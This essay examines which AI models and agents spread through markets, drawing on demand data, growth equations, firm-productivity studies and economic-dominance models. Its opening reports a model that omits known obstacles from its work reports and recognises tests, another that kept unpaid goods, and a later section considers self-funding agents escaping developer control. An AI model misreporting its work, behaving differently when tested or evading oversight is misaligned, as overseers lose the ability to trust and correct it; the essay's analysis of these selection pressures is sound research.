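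OpenAI also seems to have used its tests to set a minimum standard rather than to favour the most honest model. According to the company's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI released it less than two months after rejecting another model partly for poor reporting. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test. If models behave better in tests than in use, a developer that selects on test results may be selecting for that difference. Harris models this problem in a case where AIs gain computing power by deceiving their evaluators.

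### What customers choose

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on demand. It used data from Microsoft Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. It measured use in tokens and capability by Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combined eight benchmarks into a score on a 100-point scale. The best model in December 2025 scored above 70, but the median token came from a model that scored 44, and about nine tenths of tokens came from models that scored 60 or less.

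Customers want more capable models for some tasks than for others. The models people used for programming scored 51 on average, compared with 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. The low price for legal work is surprising, because legal mistakes can be expensive.

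More capable models cost more on average. Prices are about 3.9% higher for each extra point on the index, and about 48% higher for a ten-point lead. But the index score alone explains only a tenth of the variation in prices (on a log scale), and models with nearly the same score can differ in price by a factor of up to 100.

Much of that spread lies between closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download and run. Open models cost about 87% less at the same score, yet closed models kept between 55% and 75% of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) put closed models' average share at 80% and their average price at six times that of open models. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in quality, or that customers may avoid open models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support. *State of AI* (2026), an industry report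 on the same marketplace, concludes that customers will pay more for a model that is significantly better or that they trust more. None of these sources can separate trust from quality, so a developer's reputation may account for some of the advantage that appears to come from capability.

Demirer and colleagues measured how price affects demand by comparing companies that host the same open model. They estimate an elasticity of −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens. Its revenue rises by only about 1% (0.9 × 1.124 = 1.012). A price cut can therefore increase the number of running copies while adding almost nothing to the money available for reinvestment. Speed matters less in these data, where a host that takes twice as long to start answering sells about 9% fewer tokens.

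Both estimates cover choices between sellers of the same model, so they can't show how many customers would switch from Claude to a cheaper Gemini model. They also include choices made by OpenRouter's routing program, which takes price into account when it picks a host for customers who leave the choice to it. Part of the measured response to price therefore comes from the program, and whoever sets such a default decides where many copies run.

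Customers seldom spread their work across several models, but they often switch from one to another. On Azure, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest gave over 90% of their use to one model. On OpenRouter, the ten most popular models in December 2025 had about 60% of all use, compared with about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February.

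Some of this switching is between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The more capable model therefore added few copies to the lineage as a whole. By contrast, the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model well short of the frontier, seems to have brought in new use. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other events around the launches could have contributed.

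OpenRouter's single interface makes changing models unusually easy, so turnover is probably slower elsewhere. It handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to Nagle and Yue, and almost half of its recent use is programming. Programmers choose the highest-scoring models, so OpenRouter may overstate the general demand for capability. On Azure, too, most demand is for models below the frontier.

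### Retirement: the case of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, often because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. GPT-5 scored higher on standard tests, so capability can't explain GPT-4o's return. But GPT-5 remained the default, and OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

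A developer can reasonably retire a model that many people like if too few of them would cancel their subscriptions over it. Suppose it costs $1 million a month to keep an old model available, and each subscriber brings in $5 a month after running costs. If every user of the old model would otherwise cancel, 200,000 users are enough to justify keeping it. If only one in ten would cancel and the rest would accept the replacement, keeping it would take two million users.

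Open models are harder to retire because their creators don't control who runs them. In late 2025, 14 open models on OpenRouter each had at least ten companies hosting them, so customers could switch hosts if one dropped a model. But customers can abandon a model long before anyone withdraws it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most used models in early 2025 and had a negligible share by December.

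### Selection of dispositions

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 and brought back GPT-4o more because of how the models behaved than how well they performed. Hammond and colleagues call such character traits dispositions and distinguish them from capabilities. A disposition can be largely independent of an agent's assigned goal and still affect how the agent pursues it. Dispositions and capabilities are linked, though, because an agent may become more deceptive only after it has learned to deceive reliably. A more capable model can therefore show a bad disposition that its predecessor was too weak to act on.

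Which dispositions spread depends on how people choose agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that selecting agents on their performance relative to others could favour aggression, dishonesty and spite, because an agent then benefits when others do worse. They also warn that human preferences can reinforce flattery. An owner who looked only at the final balances in Andon Labs' September games would have picked GPT-6 Sol, which kept goods it had not paid for. OpenAI's release tests selected against such behaviour, at least where they could detect it.

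An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, described by Hammond and colleagues, shows that disposition can matter a lot among models of similar capability. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time across generations. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. The populations also ended up with different average resources.

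But cooperative agents that do well among themselves might lose to less cooperative ones in a mixed market. Hammond and colleagues treat it as an open question whether rewarding relative performance makes agents more prone to conflict than rewarding absolute performance does.

### Does competition favour the most capable agent?

A natural reply is that buyers can't indulge their tastes for long. A company that picks a charming but weaker agent will lose business to a rival with a better one, so competition between companies should push them all towards the most capable agent. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, gives this idea a formal setting, in which firms compete with each other while agents also compete within each firm. He uses the Price equation, which relates the change in a population's average trait to how strongly that trait goes with growth. For competing agents whose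 own capability stays fixed, it reduces to:

change in average capability = covariance of growth factor and capability / average growth factor

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose three agents have 100 copies each, and customers prefer the middle one because it is cheap and good enough.

| Agent | Capability score | Copies now | Copies next month | Share next month |
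|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | 100 | 110 | 33.3% |
| Middle | 80 | 100 | 130 | 39.4% |
| Weak | 70 | 100 | 90 | 27.3% |

The growth factors are 1.1, 1.3 and 0.9, and their covariance with capability is 0.667. Dividing this by the average growth factor of 1.1 gives a 0.61-point rise in average capability, from 80 to 80.61, even though the strongest agent gained no share. Evidence that buyers are moving towards better models therefore doesn't show that the best model is gaining share.

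The demand data look much like this example. The median token's score on OpenRouter rose from 30 in January 2025 to 44 by the end of the year, which supports the reply. In the published version of their study, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, Demirer and his co-authors conclude that firms use falling prices to upgrade to more capable models. A model that does not improve loses customers quickly. Programmers, for example, moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 to 4 to 4.5 as each came out.

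But the next model to lead in programming was Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI promoted as fast and cheap. No model led in every use, and most tokens went to models well below the best available. Customers seem to require a minimum capability for each job, which rises over time, and to choose among the models that meet it on price, speed and trust. In programming the minimum is high, so the pressure is closer to what the reply predicts. In translation, paying for a frontier model may not measurably improve a company's results.

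*Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, finds that customers adopt new models rapidly at first and that use stabilises within weeks. A better model therefore gets a jump in use more often than a permanently higher growth rate, and its developer needs another release to get another jump.

### If agents bought their own computing power

An agent that could keep its earnings and spend them on more copies of itself would still depend on the developer if it ran on a closed model, because the developer could raise its fees or retire the model. If the agent ran on an open model, it could rent hardware from any willing host and start copies without a developer's approval, and no developer could retire the model. Customers would still decide how much the agent earned, and hosts, banks and courts could still cut it off.

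The owner's decision about how much profit to withdraw would no longer limit growth, so selection would also act on an agent's willingness to reinvest. In the earlier example, two agents earn 20% and 22% a month. If the weaker one reinvests all its profit while the stronger one still gives half to its owner, the weaker one's share of their combined resources grows from half to about 72% in a year.

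Selection on honesty would also change if agents funded themselves. OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra from customers because it controlled the weights and had tested the model before release. A self-funded agent with the same habits would grow more slowly only if a customer, supplier or host noticed them and stopped dealing with it.

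## When reinvested gains widen a lead

When each reinvested dollar adds a dollar of resources, an agent's growth rate is its return multiplied by the share of its gains it reinvests. An agent that earns 12% a year and reinvests half grows by 6% a year. A weaker agent that earns 8% and reinvests everything grows by 8%, and if the two start level, it holds 54.7% of their combined resources after ten years. To keep up, the stronger agent would have to reinvest two thirds of its gains. Its capability raises only its return, and whoever controls the money decides how much to reinvest.

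An agent that controls its own money may leave it idle. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) let 100 language-model agents earn wages, run businesses and set prices in a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The researchers gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each. After 311 time steps, the recipients still held 96.7% of that money. Changing the underlying language model altered every outcome the researchers measured, so readiness to reinvest may also differ between models. However, the town's money supply was fixed, so investing offered the agents less than it would in a growing economy.

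### The most patient owner

When people own the agents, the owners' patience can matter as much as the agents' skill. The economist Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if everyone earns the same return, the most patient people end up with nearly all the wealth. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980.

The simplest case assumes that each doubling of an owner's spending brings the same extra satisfaction. The owner's best plan is then to spend a fixed fraction of their wealth every year, equal to their discount rate, which is the rate at which they mark down future satisfaction. What they don't spend stays invested:

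growth rate of wealth = return − discount rate

If two owners both earn 8%, and their discount rates are 2% and 4%, their wealth grows at 6% and 4%. If they start with equal wealth, the patient owner has 88% of the combined wealth after a century and 98% after two. A better agent can make up for an owner's impatience, but each extra percentage point in the discount rate requires an extra percentage point of return. Here, the impatient owner would need a return of 10% to keep their share constant.

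The result takes a long time to matter, and the saver has to stay patient throughout. A family's heirs or a company's next shareholders may want to spend the money. An AI agent that owned its resources and had stable goals might stick to a savings plan for longer than a family or company would.

### Values that favour only growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an extreme version of this idea in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He sets aside the problem of getting AI systems to do what their owners want, and imagines that AIs do all the work on behalf of whatever values direct them. He asks whether good values could compete with "locust-like" ones, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible.

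Extreme thrift alone would not give the locusts an advantage, because someone who wants to create happy lives can also reinvest everything for a very long time and create them later. This is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith illustrates with a utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips. The two behave identically until they have to decide how to use the resources they have accumulated. Copying fails when growth uses up what the owner was saving for. In his main example, locusts reach a new galaxy and burn it to get to the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to do something with that galaxy can't match their speed without giving up that goal.

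Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, have to protect vulnerable humans, and spend effort checking that their plans are right or that their successors share their values. Each handicap lowers either the return or the share reinvested.

Carlsmith considers several replies. One is that the parties could agree to hold back, as two countries might end an arms race that both find wasteful. But locusts want the burning for its own sake, so they have no reason to agree. The remaining option is to restrict competition itself, by forbidding anyone to create such agents or by limiting how much they can grow. He thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but it alarms him, since the necessary controls could bring tyranny or stagnation and might not work.

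Another reply is that if defending territory in space is easier than attacking it, faster growth won't help the locusts take what others already hold. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defense is easier. A commenter on the talk put the chance at roughly 80%, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith also allows that a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds, because building spaceships takes intelligence and consciousness may come with intelligence, but this wouldn't make losing to them less likely.

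The strongest objection to treating the argument as a forecast is that Carlsmith picks the rival values, so he can pick ones that win. He raised this himself when a listener asked whether failures of the strategy-stealing assumption might favour either side. He concedes that it is slightly unfair, and that whatever process generates real competitors may never produce locusts. At present, AI agents spread because developers release them and customers pay for them, and neither group has much use for an agent that only wants to grow. But markets are a limited safeguard because, as Carlsmith told another questioner, they serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them, so agents with enough wealth of their own would become customers too.

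### Returns to scale

So far the return has stayed the same however large the agent became. That was plainly untrue of the vending machines, where an agent with $15,000 in the bank earned no more per day than it had with a few thousand. In another business, a larger agent might earn more on each dollar than a small one. A single equation covers all of these cases:

dR/dt = aR^b

In the equation dR/dt = aR^b, R is the agent's resources and dR/dt is how fast they increase. The number a combines the agent's productivity with its reinvestment share, and b describes the returns to scale of reinvestment. Dividing both sides by R gives the proportional growth rate, aR^(b−1). As the agent gets bigger, this rate falls if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1, and rises if b is above 1. For an agent running a vending machine that is already full, b is about 0, because having more money doesn't help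 it earn faster.

In this example, two agents each start with one unit of resources, and a is 0.10 a year for the first and 0.11 for the second. The table gives the ratio of the second agent's resources to the first's.

| b | After 10 years | After 18 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.17 | Settles at 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 2.72 | Grows exponentially |
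| 1.5 | 1.23 | 100 | – | Leader runs away in year 18.2, rival in year 20 |

With b at 0.5, the more capable agent stays ahead, but its percentage lead stops growing once it is 21% larger than its rival. At that point, its size lowers its growth rate by a factor of 1.1 (the square root of 1.21), which exactly cancels its advantage in a, so both agents grow at the same rate. With b at 0.9, returns diminish more mildly, and the leader ends up 2.59 times as large as its rival (1.1 to the tenth power).

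When b is 1, each agent's growth rate stays constant, so the gap between the rates is permanent and the ratio compounds. People usually have this case in mind when they assume that a small lead ends in dominance.

With b at 1.5, each gain speeds up later growth so much that the equation reaches infinity on a particular date. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying by then. The leader's date comes only about 9% sooner than its rival's, but in year 18 the leader has 10,000 times its starting resources, while the rival has 100 times its own.

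The value of b also determines whether being bigger is an advantage in itself. Suppose both agents have the same a, but one starts twice as large. With b at 0.5, the ratio between them falls from 2 towards 1, reaching 1.14 after a century. With b at 1, it stays at 2. With b at 1.5, the larger agent reaches infinity in the model after 14 years and the smaller one after 20.

### Which case fits AI?

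Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* raises the same question about countries. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. But if advanced AI leads to a long enough period of accelerating growth, the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. Forethought concludes that the leader could reach that share only by trying hard, and does not consider whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

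Accelerating growth would require b above 1, and automation is the main reason to expect that. Today a company can double its machines, but it can't double the number of people in the world, so each new machine eventually has fewer workers to run it. If AI systems can do the work, buying more computers also adds workers, and doubling everything doubles output. If some of the extra workers do research that makes everything else more productive, output more than doubles. A 2021 report from Open Philanthropy finds that sufficiently rapid automation would give increasing returns to capital and technology alone. It also covers the counter-arguments that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, that a few tasks nobody can automate could hold up the rest, and that growth of 30% a year has no precedent. It concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

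For a single agent, b depends on what it can buy. Buying more copies of itself, each serving new customers, could keep b close to 1 until the customers run out. Research could push b above 1, since an improvement that makes every copy 10% better is worth more to an agent that runs more copies. The same agent may therefore move from one case to another as it grows. Evidence on firms also casts doubt on whether higher returns reliably lead to expansion.

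Capability can also depend on wealth. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, warns of a loop in which richer people and companies buy better agents, use them to extract more money from everyone else, and spend that money on even better agents. In the equation, a would then rise with R, which has the same effect as a higher b.

Some evidence links better agents to more money, including the negotiation study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, cited in *Virtual Agent Economies*, and Anthropic's office market. The link from more money to better agents is weaker, because developers sell most of their models to anyone at a listed price. Someone with $10 million and someone with $10 billion can usually rent the same model. The richer person can pay for more reasoning, but more reasoning made Claude Opus 4.8 a worse shopkeeper. For gains to keep compounding, extra money has to keep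 buying extra capability, for instance by funding the training of a model that nobody else can use.

### A model of lasting economic leads

The fullest account of such loops is a model of two rival economic blocs by Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND. It follows three gaps between a leader and a follower: how good their AI technology is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. After an initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

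change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − penalty for lack of hardware

change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, mostly because rivals imitate the leader. The other terms connect the gaps. Developers learn from the systems they deploy (β), better technology is easier to deploy (ρ), and a richer bloc builds more hardware (μ). When hardware is scarce, the leader learns only from the systems it can run, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation.

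Sytsma derives three conditions under which a lead widens instead of fading.

| Route to a lasting lead | Condition |
|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up further AI progress | λx > 0 |
| Deployment and technology feed each other, with plentiful hardware | βρ > λxλz |
| Income pays for hardware, with scarce hardware | βμ > λx(λh + μ) |

The last two conditions matter when λx is negative, meaning a technology lead would fade without other support. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, all three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware, βρ is 0.08, which exceeds the λxλz value of 0.0225, so the lead widens. With scarce hardware, βμ is 0.01, which is less than the 0.015 on the other side of the condition, so the lead fades. If μ were 0.1, meaning hardware responded twice as strongly to income, the two sides would be 0.02 and 0.0075, and the lead would widen despite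 the scarcity. A shortage of chips can therefore hold a leader back or protect its position, depending on how much of its extra income goes into more chips.

The gaps in this model are logarithms, so when a gap grows by a steady percentage, the ratio between the blocs grows at a rising percentage rate. Under a constant growth advantage, that rate would stay the same. A log gap of 0.5 means that the leader's level on that measure is 1.65 times the other bloc's. If the gap grows by 10% a year, the ratio is 3.7 after ten years and 29 after 20. That looks more like the case with b above 1 than the one with b equal to 1.

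Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months and parameters drawn from wide ranges. About a fifth of the runs converged. Between 39% and 62% produced a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, and the share rose with longer head starts and faster investment.

Those percentages are little evidence of how likely the outcome is, because they depend heavily on the range for λx. Sytsma sampled λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology reinforces itself in about five eighths of the draws, and all of those diverge within his ranges for the other parameters. The upper limit combines three guesses: automated research speeds up software progress fourfold, half of that progress matters for overall technology, and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader.

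Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. The other 82 came from roughly 1,500 draws with a negative λx, so about 5% of those draws reached the gap. Almost all of those 82 relied on the hardware route. The model therefore strongly supports the claim that self-improving technology would make a lead last, but gives much weaker support to the claim that reinvestment could produce extreme dominance without it. Reinvestment-driven leads were also easier to stop. When the follower began a strong campaign at a fivefold income gap to restrict the leader's technology and hardware, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving technology, but only 12% of those with it.

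Several of the model's simplifications favour divergence. It assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that the λ terms stay the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster from further behind, runaway leads would become very large but finite. The model also leaves out differences in patience, since both blocs save the same fraction of their income.

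### Diminishing returns to training

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about capability. It compares a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year with one that also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 annually. For both, better chips multiply the computation each dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply the value of that computation by 2.8. The poorer developer's effective computing power therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the richer one's grows 14-fold.

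They measure capability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better, and the loss depends on effective computing power C:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computing power can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss above that floor by 30%, so each increase brings a smaller absolute improvement. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, while it still has a lot of loss to remove. Later it has almost none left, and the poorer developer, helped by the shared improvements, approaches the same floor. Under these assumptions, the gap between them peaks after 3.3 years. With an older estimate of the scaling law, in which computing power brings slower gains, it peaks after about ten years.

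The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and it was largest at a time their theory had not predicted.

The theory also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Developers increasingly train models on tasks and on data that other models generate, which may have no comparable floor. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, adds that small differences in performance can have large effects in competitive games, and a player whose computing power keeps growing exponentially might keep pulling away. Even in these games, the advantage may shrink as both players approach perfect play.

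### Why the models disagree

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, shows how much the group's conclusion depends on the choice of measure. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, because both developers end up near the limit. On a measure without a limit, given some mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Few useful measures rise that slowly. For example, the number of times a developer has halved its error rate rises with the logarithm of computing power.

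For the two developers in the *Meek Models* paper, halving the avoidable error takes roughly 90 times as much computing power, so the richer developer does it every 1.7 years and the poorer one every 3.3 years.

| Year | Richer developer's annual spending | Its lead in loss | Its lead in halvings of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 2.85 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 | 5.69 |

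The lead almost disappears on one scale and keeps growing on the other, though the models are the same. (The last row also shows that the richer developer can't keep to its schedule. By year 20 it would be spending about as much as the whole world produces in a year. Once its spending stops growing faster than its rival's, even the lead in halvings stops increasing.)

An advantage between competing agents should be measured on the scale that their earnings follow. Fogelson and colleagues describe two engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants as little of it as possible to be wrong, so the difference between success rates of 99% and 99.9% hardly matters. The other wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its jobs, and one that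 gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A better agent keeps this kind of advantage only if clients keep bringing longer jobs, because the weaker agent eventually finishes nearly all jobs of a fixed length too.

Sytsma therefore disagrees with Gundlach and colleagues partly because they measure different things. Sytsma's technology gap is a logarithm with no upper limit, and it directly affects income. Gundlach and colleagues measure loss, which has a floor, and don't model income. They also model feedback differently. In Sytsma's model, a technology lead can speed up the leader's later progress, whereas Gundlach and colleagues fix the richer developer's spending in advance and assume both developers benefit equally from better algorithms. If the leader's own AI systems discovered the better algorithms and the leader kept them secret, the poorer developer would lose its main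 way of catching up.

Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right about capability, wealth need not converge. An online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses the example of DeepSeek to argue that catching up in model quality does not close the gap in data centres. DeepSeek is the Chinese developer whose R1 model appeared to match leading American models at much lower cost in January 2025.

A temporary lead in capability can leave a permanent lead in resources. Suppose, for illustration, that each 0.1 of difference in loss gives the richer developer's agents a growth advantage of five percentage points a year, and that b is 1. The advantage peaks at about ten points and then fades. Over all the years, it adds 0.97 to the log of the resource ratio, so if both sides' agents start with equal resources, the leader's end with 2.6 times as much as the other side's, or about 72% of the total.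 The ratio then stays there, because equally capable agents grow equally fast. If b were below 1, the poorer side would eventually catch up in resources as well. The richer side would keep pulling away if b were above 1, because of its size, long after its agents had stopped being better.

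## Why more productive firms often do not grow faster

Firms are the best-measured case of competitors that differ in ability, and economists have used their annual accounts to check whether better firms grow faster. These studies usually measure ability as labour productivity, which is value added per employee. Value added is revenue minus the cost of the goods and services a firm buys from other businesses. A bakery with ten workers that sells $1 million of bread and spends $400,000 on flour, energy and other supplies has a productivity of $60,000 per worker. Some studies instead use total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs, including machines.

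In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) report that British manufacturers one standard deviation above their industry's average productivity are more than three times as productive as those one standard deviation below it. Many economic models predict that such gaps will show up in market shares. Dosi and colleagues write one version of this prediction as a replicator equation, in which a firm gains share whenever its productivity is above the industry average. A firm that stays above the average keeps gaining share, so the equation assumes a lasting relationship between productivity and growth.

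### How economists test the link

The usual test is a regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts firms' growth from their productivity. The line's slope, which is the extra growth associated with extra productivity, is easy to confuse with the share of variance explained, which is how much of the difference in growth between firms the line accounts for. If that share is 15%, knowing every firm's productivity reduces the typical error in predicting growth by only about 8% (the square root of 0.85 is 0.92). With data on thousands of firms, researchers can be confident that the slope is positive even when productivity explains almost none of the variation in growth.

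Most of these studies compare a firm with others in the same industry and year, so a boom that raises every firm's sales equally does not affect the result.

### Established firms in Europe and North America

In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues followed Italian manufacturers from 1991 to 2004 and French ones from 1989 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees. When they sorted one year's textile firms into 15 equal groups by productivity, average sales growth was about the same in every group. The same was true of machine-tool makers. They then tested whether a firm grew faster in the years when it was more productive, using a regression with a separate constant for each firm to absorb any lasting traits. In almost every industry it did, but only slightly.

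Bottazzi and colleagues' index of productivity's explanatory power averages 0.12 in Italy and 0.13 in France. They multiply it by the share of variance that the whole model explains, and conclude that productivity typically accounts for less than 5% of the variance in growth. But the formula they print for the index already divides by the total variance of growth, so the multiplication seems to scale it down a second time. If so, productivity accounts for 12% to 13% of the variance, which is still low but much closer to what later studies found.

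Productivity predicts profits far better than it predicts growth. The same index averages 0.35 in Italy and 0.42 in France when the regression predicts profit margins from productivity, but only 0.10 and 0.07 when it predicts growth from profit margins. More productive firms do earn more, but the extra earnings mostly don't turn into expansion. If an agent's growth rate is written as earnings times the share reinvested times the resources gained per unit reinvested, earnings rise with productivity as expected, and the weak link between productivity and growth comes from the other two factors.

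A firm's productivity also persists much more than its growth does. Bottazzi and colleagues find that productivity carries over almost entirely from one year to the next. But a firm that grows ten percentage points faster than average one year grows, on average, only about two points faster than average the next. If productivity were the main cause of growth, growth would persist too.

Dosi and colleagues applied a similar method to 36,144 manufacturers in four countries between 2000 and 2007. The earlier method attributes any benefit of being permanently more productive to the firm's unexplained traits, so they added each firm's average productivity over the period as a predictor. The results below are medians across industries.

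| Country | Firms | Growth variance explained by productivity | Explained by productivity and each firm's fixed traits | Explained by productivity, using multi-year averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 19% | 41% | about 10% |
| Germany | 7,296 | 18% | 65% | about 15% |
| UK | 10,428 | 14% | 40% | about 10% |
| US | 3,049 | 15% | 52% | about 15% |

The figures show no sign that selection is stronger in the US and the UK, even though markets there are less regulated. No industry stands out in all four countries. In the UK and the US, productivity mattered somewhat more for firms with fewer than 250 employees than for larger ones.

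### A jump in size, not a faster pace

In the four-country study, firms' growth was much more closely related to changes in their productivity than to its level. Dosi and colleagues predicted each year's growth from productivity in the same year and the year before. The two slopes were about +0.2 and −0.2, so they nearly cancel for a firm whose productivity stays the same. A firm that has been far ahead of its industry for years therefore grows about as fast as the rest. A firm that becomes 10% more productive relative to its industry grows about two percentage points faster that year, even if it started near the bottom. When Dosi and colleagues separated the effects of levels and changes, changes accounted for nearly all of the explained variance.

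A one-time improvement then produces a one-time gain in size. If the slopes held exactly, a firm that doubled its relative productivity and kept the lead forever would end up about 15% larger than otherwise (2 to the power 0.2 is 1.149), then grow at the same pace as its rivals. *Measuring productivity dispersion* (Yang, Heinrich and colleagues, 2019) reports a consistent finding, that more productive firms tend to be larger. Productivity seems to affect how big a firm gets more than how fast it keeps growing. Similarly, a better AI model on OpenRouter usually gets a jump in use that levels off within weeks.

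Even the effect of changes in productivity may be partly an illusion, because value added rises with sales. Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $20 million of goods and spends $10 million on supplies, so its productivity is $100,000 per worker. Demand then rises by 10%, and the firm meets it with the same staff and 10% more supplies. Its sales have grown by 10% and its productivity is now $110,000 per worker, although the firm has not become more capable. Dosi and colleagues found that past growth does not predict later productivity, but that check can't rule out growth raising productivity within the same year. They also could not include factors such as research spending, and they argue that these omissions would mostly make productivity look more important than it is. Both problems suggest that the true link is weaker than the table indicates.

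### New firms

Selection might be harsher on new firms, which have no reserves or loyal customers to protect them. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, used a survey of services as well as manufacturing to study 863 independent US firms founded in 2004 and tracked until 2011. Because the predictors overlap, they estimated how much each one contributed to the regression's fit by removing the predictors in every possible order and averaging how much the fit worsened when that one was removed.

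Productivity explained 19% to 21% of the variance in growth, depending on the method, and profitability about 1.4%. As with the established firms, almost all of productivity's share came from changes in productivity, while its level explained only about 0.1% of the variance. Productivity explained 11% of the variance in high-tech industries, compared with 20% in low-tech ones. The researchers offer several possible reasons, including two that fit many AI companies: a young technology firm may depend more on inventing a product than on making it efficiently, and investors may keep the firm alive until the product is ready.

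Survival followed productivity more clearly. Each year, 9.1% of the least productive fifth of firms closed, compared with 4.3% of the most productive fifth. If a firm stayed in the same fifth for seven years, its chance of surviving would be about 51% at the bottom and 74% at the top. But 29% of the firms that closed came from the top two fifths, so high productivity was far from a guarantee. (These figures leave out firms that merged or found a buyer, since many of those were successes.)

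### When the most productive firms invest less

In Canada, the most productive firms grow more slowly than firms of middling productivity, and so do the least productive. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025) found this inverted U in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, which used tax records to compare productivity with growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Because firms at both ends grow slowly, an industry tends to grow less when productivity varies more among its firms. A 1% increase in the spread of productivity is associated with a 0.06 percentage point fall in the industry's growth rate.

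Measuring growth by fixed assets may explain part of this pattern. The team's slides, *Dispersion de la productivité et croissance des entreprises au Canada*, cover all registered firms from 2007 to 2019, about 6.7 million observations. They show that firms with more capital per worker tend to be more productive but invest less in new capital. A factory that has just installed modern machines will be productive and have little reason to buy more. Its sales could still be rising quickly, so the Canadian result does not directly contradict the European ones.

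### Evidence that markets do select

Other economists find that markets do favour better firms, but these may not be the more efficient ones. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) distinguishes physical productivity (the quantity of goods a plant makes from its inputs) from profitability, which also depends on price. It finds that plants' survival was more closely related to profitability than to physical productivity.

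Physical productivity and revenue per worker can rank firms in opposite orders. Suppose one concrete plant makes 100 tonnes per worker and sells it for $90 a tonne, while another makes 90 tonnes per worker and sells it for $110 a tonne because it is next to a large building site. The first plant is 11% more productive physically, but the second brings in 10% more revenue per worker. If the market drives out the first plant, it is selecting strictly, but for revenue rather than efficiency.

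An AI capability test is closer to tonnes per worker than to revenue per worker, because it measures how many tasks are completed, not what anyone would pay for them. Value added already reflects price and demand and still predicts firm growth poorly, so one might expect a test score to predict it even less well.

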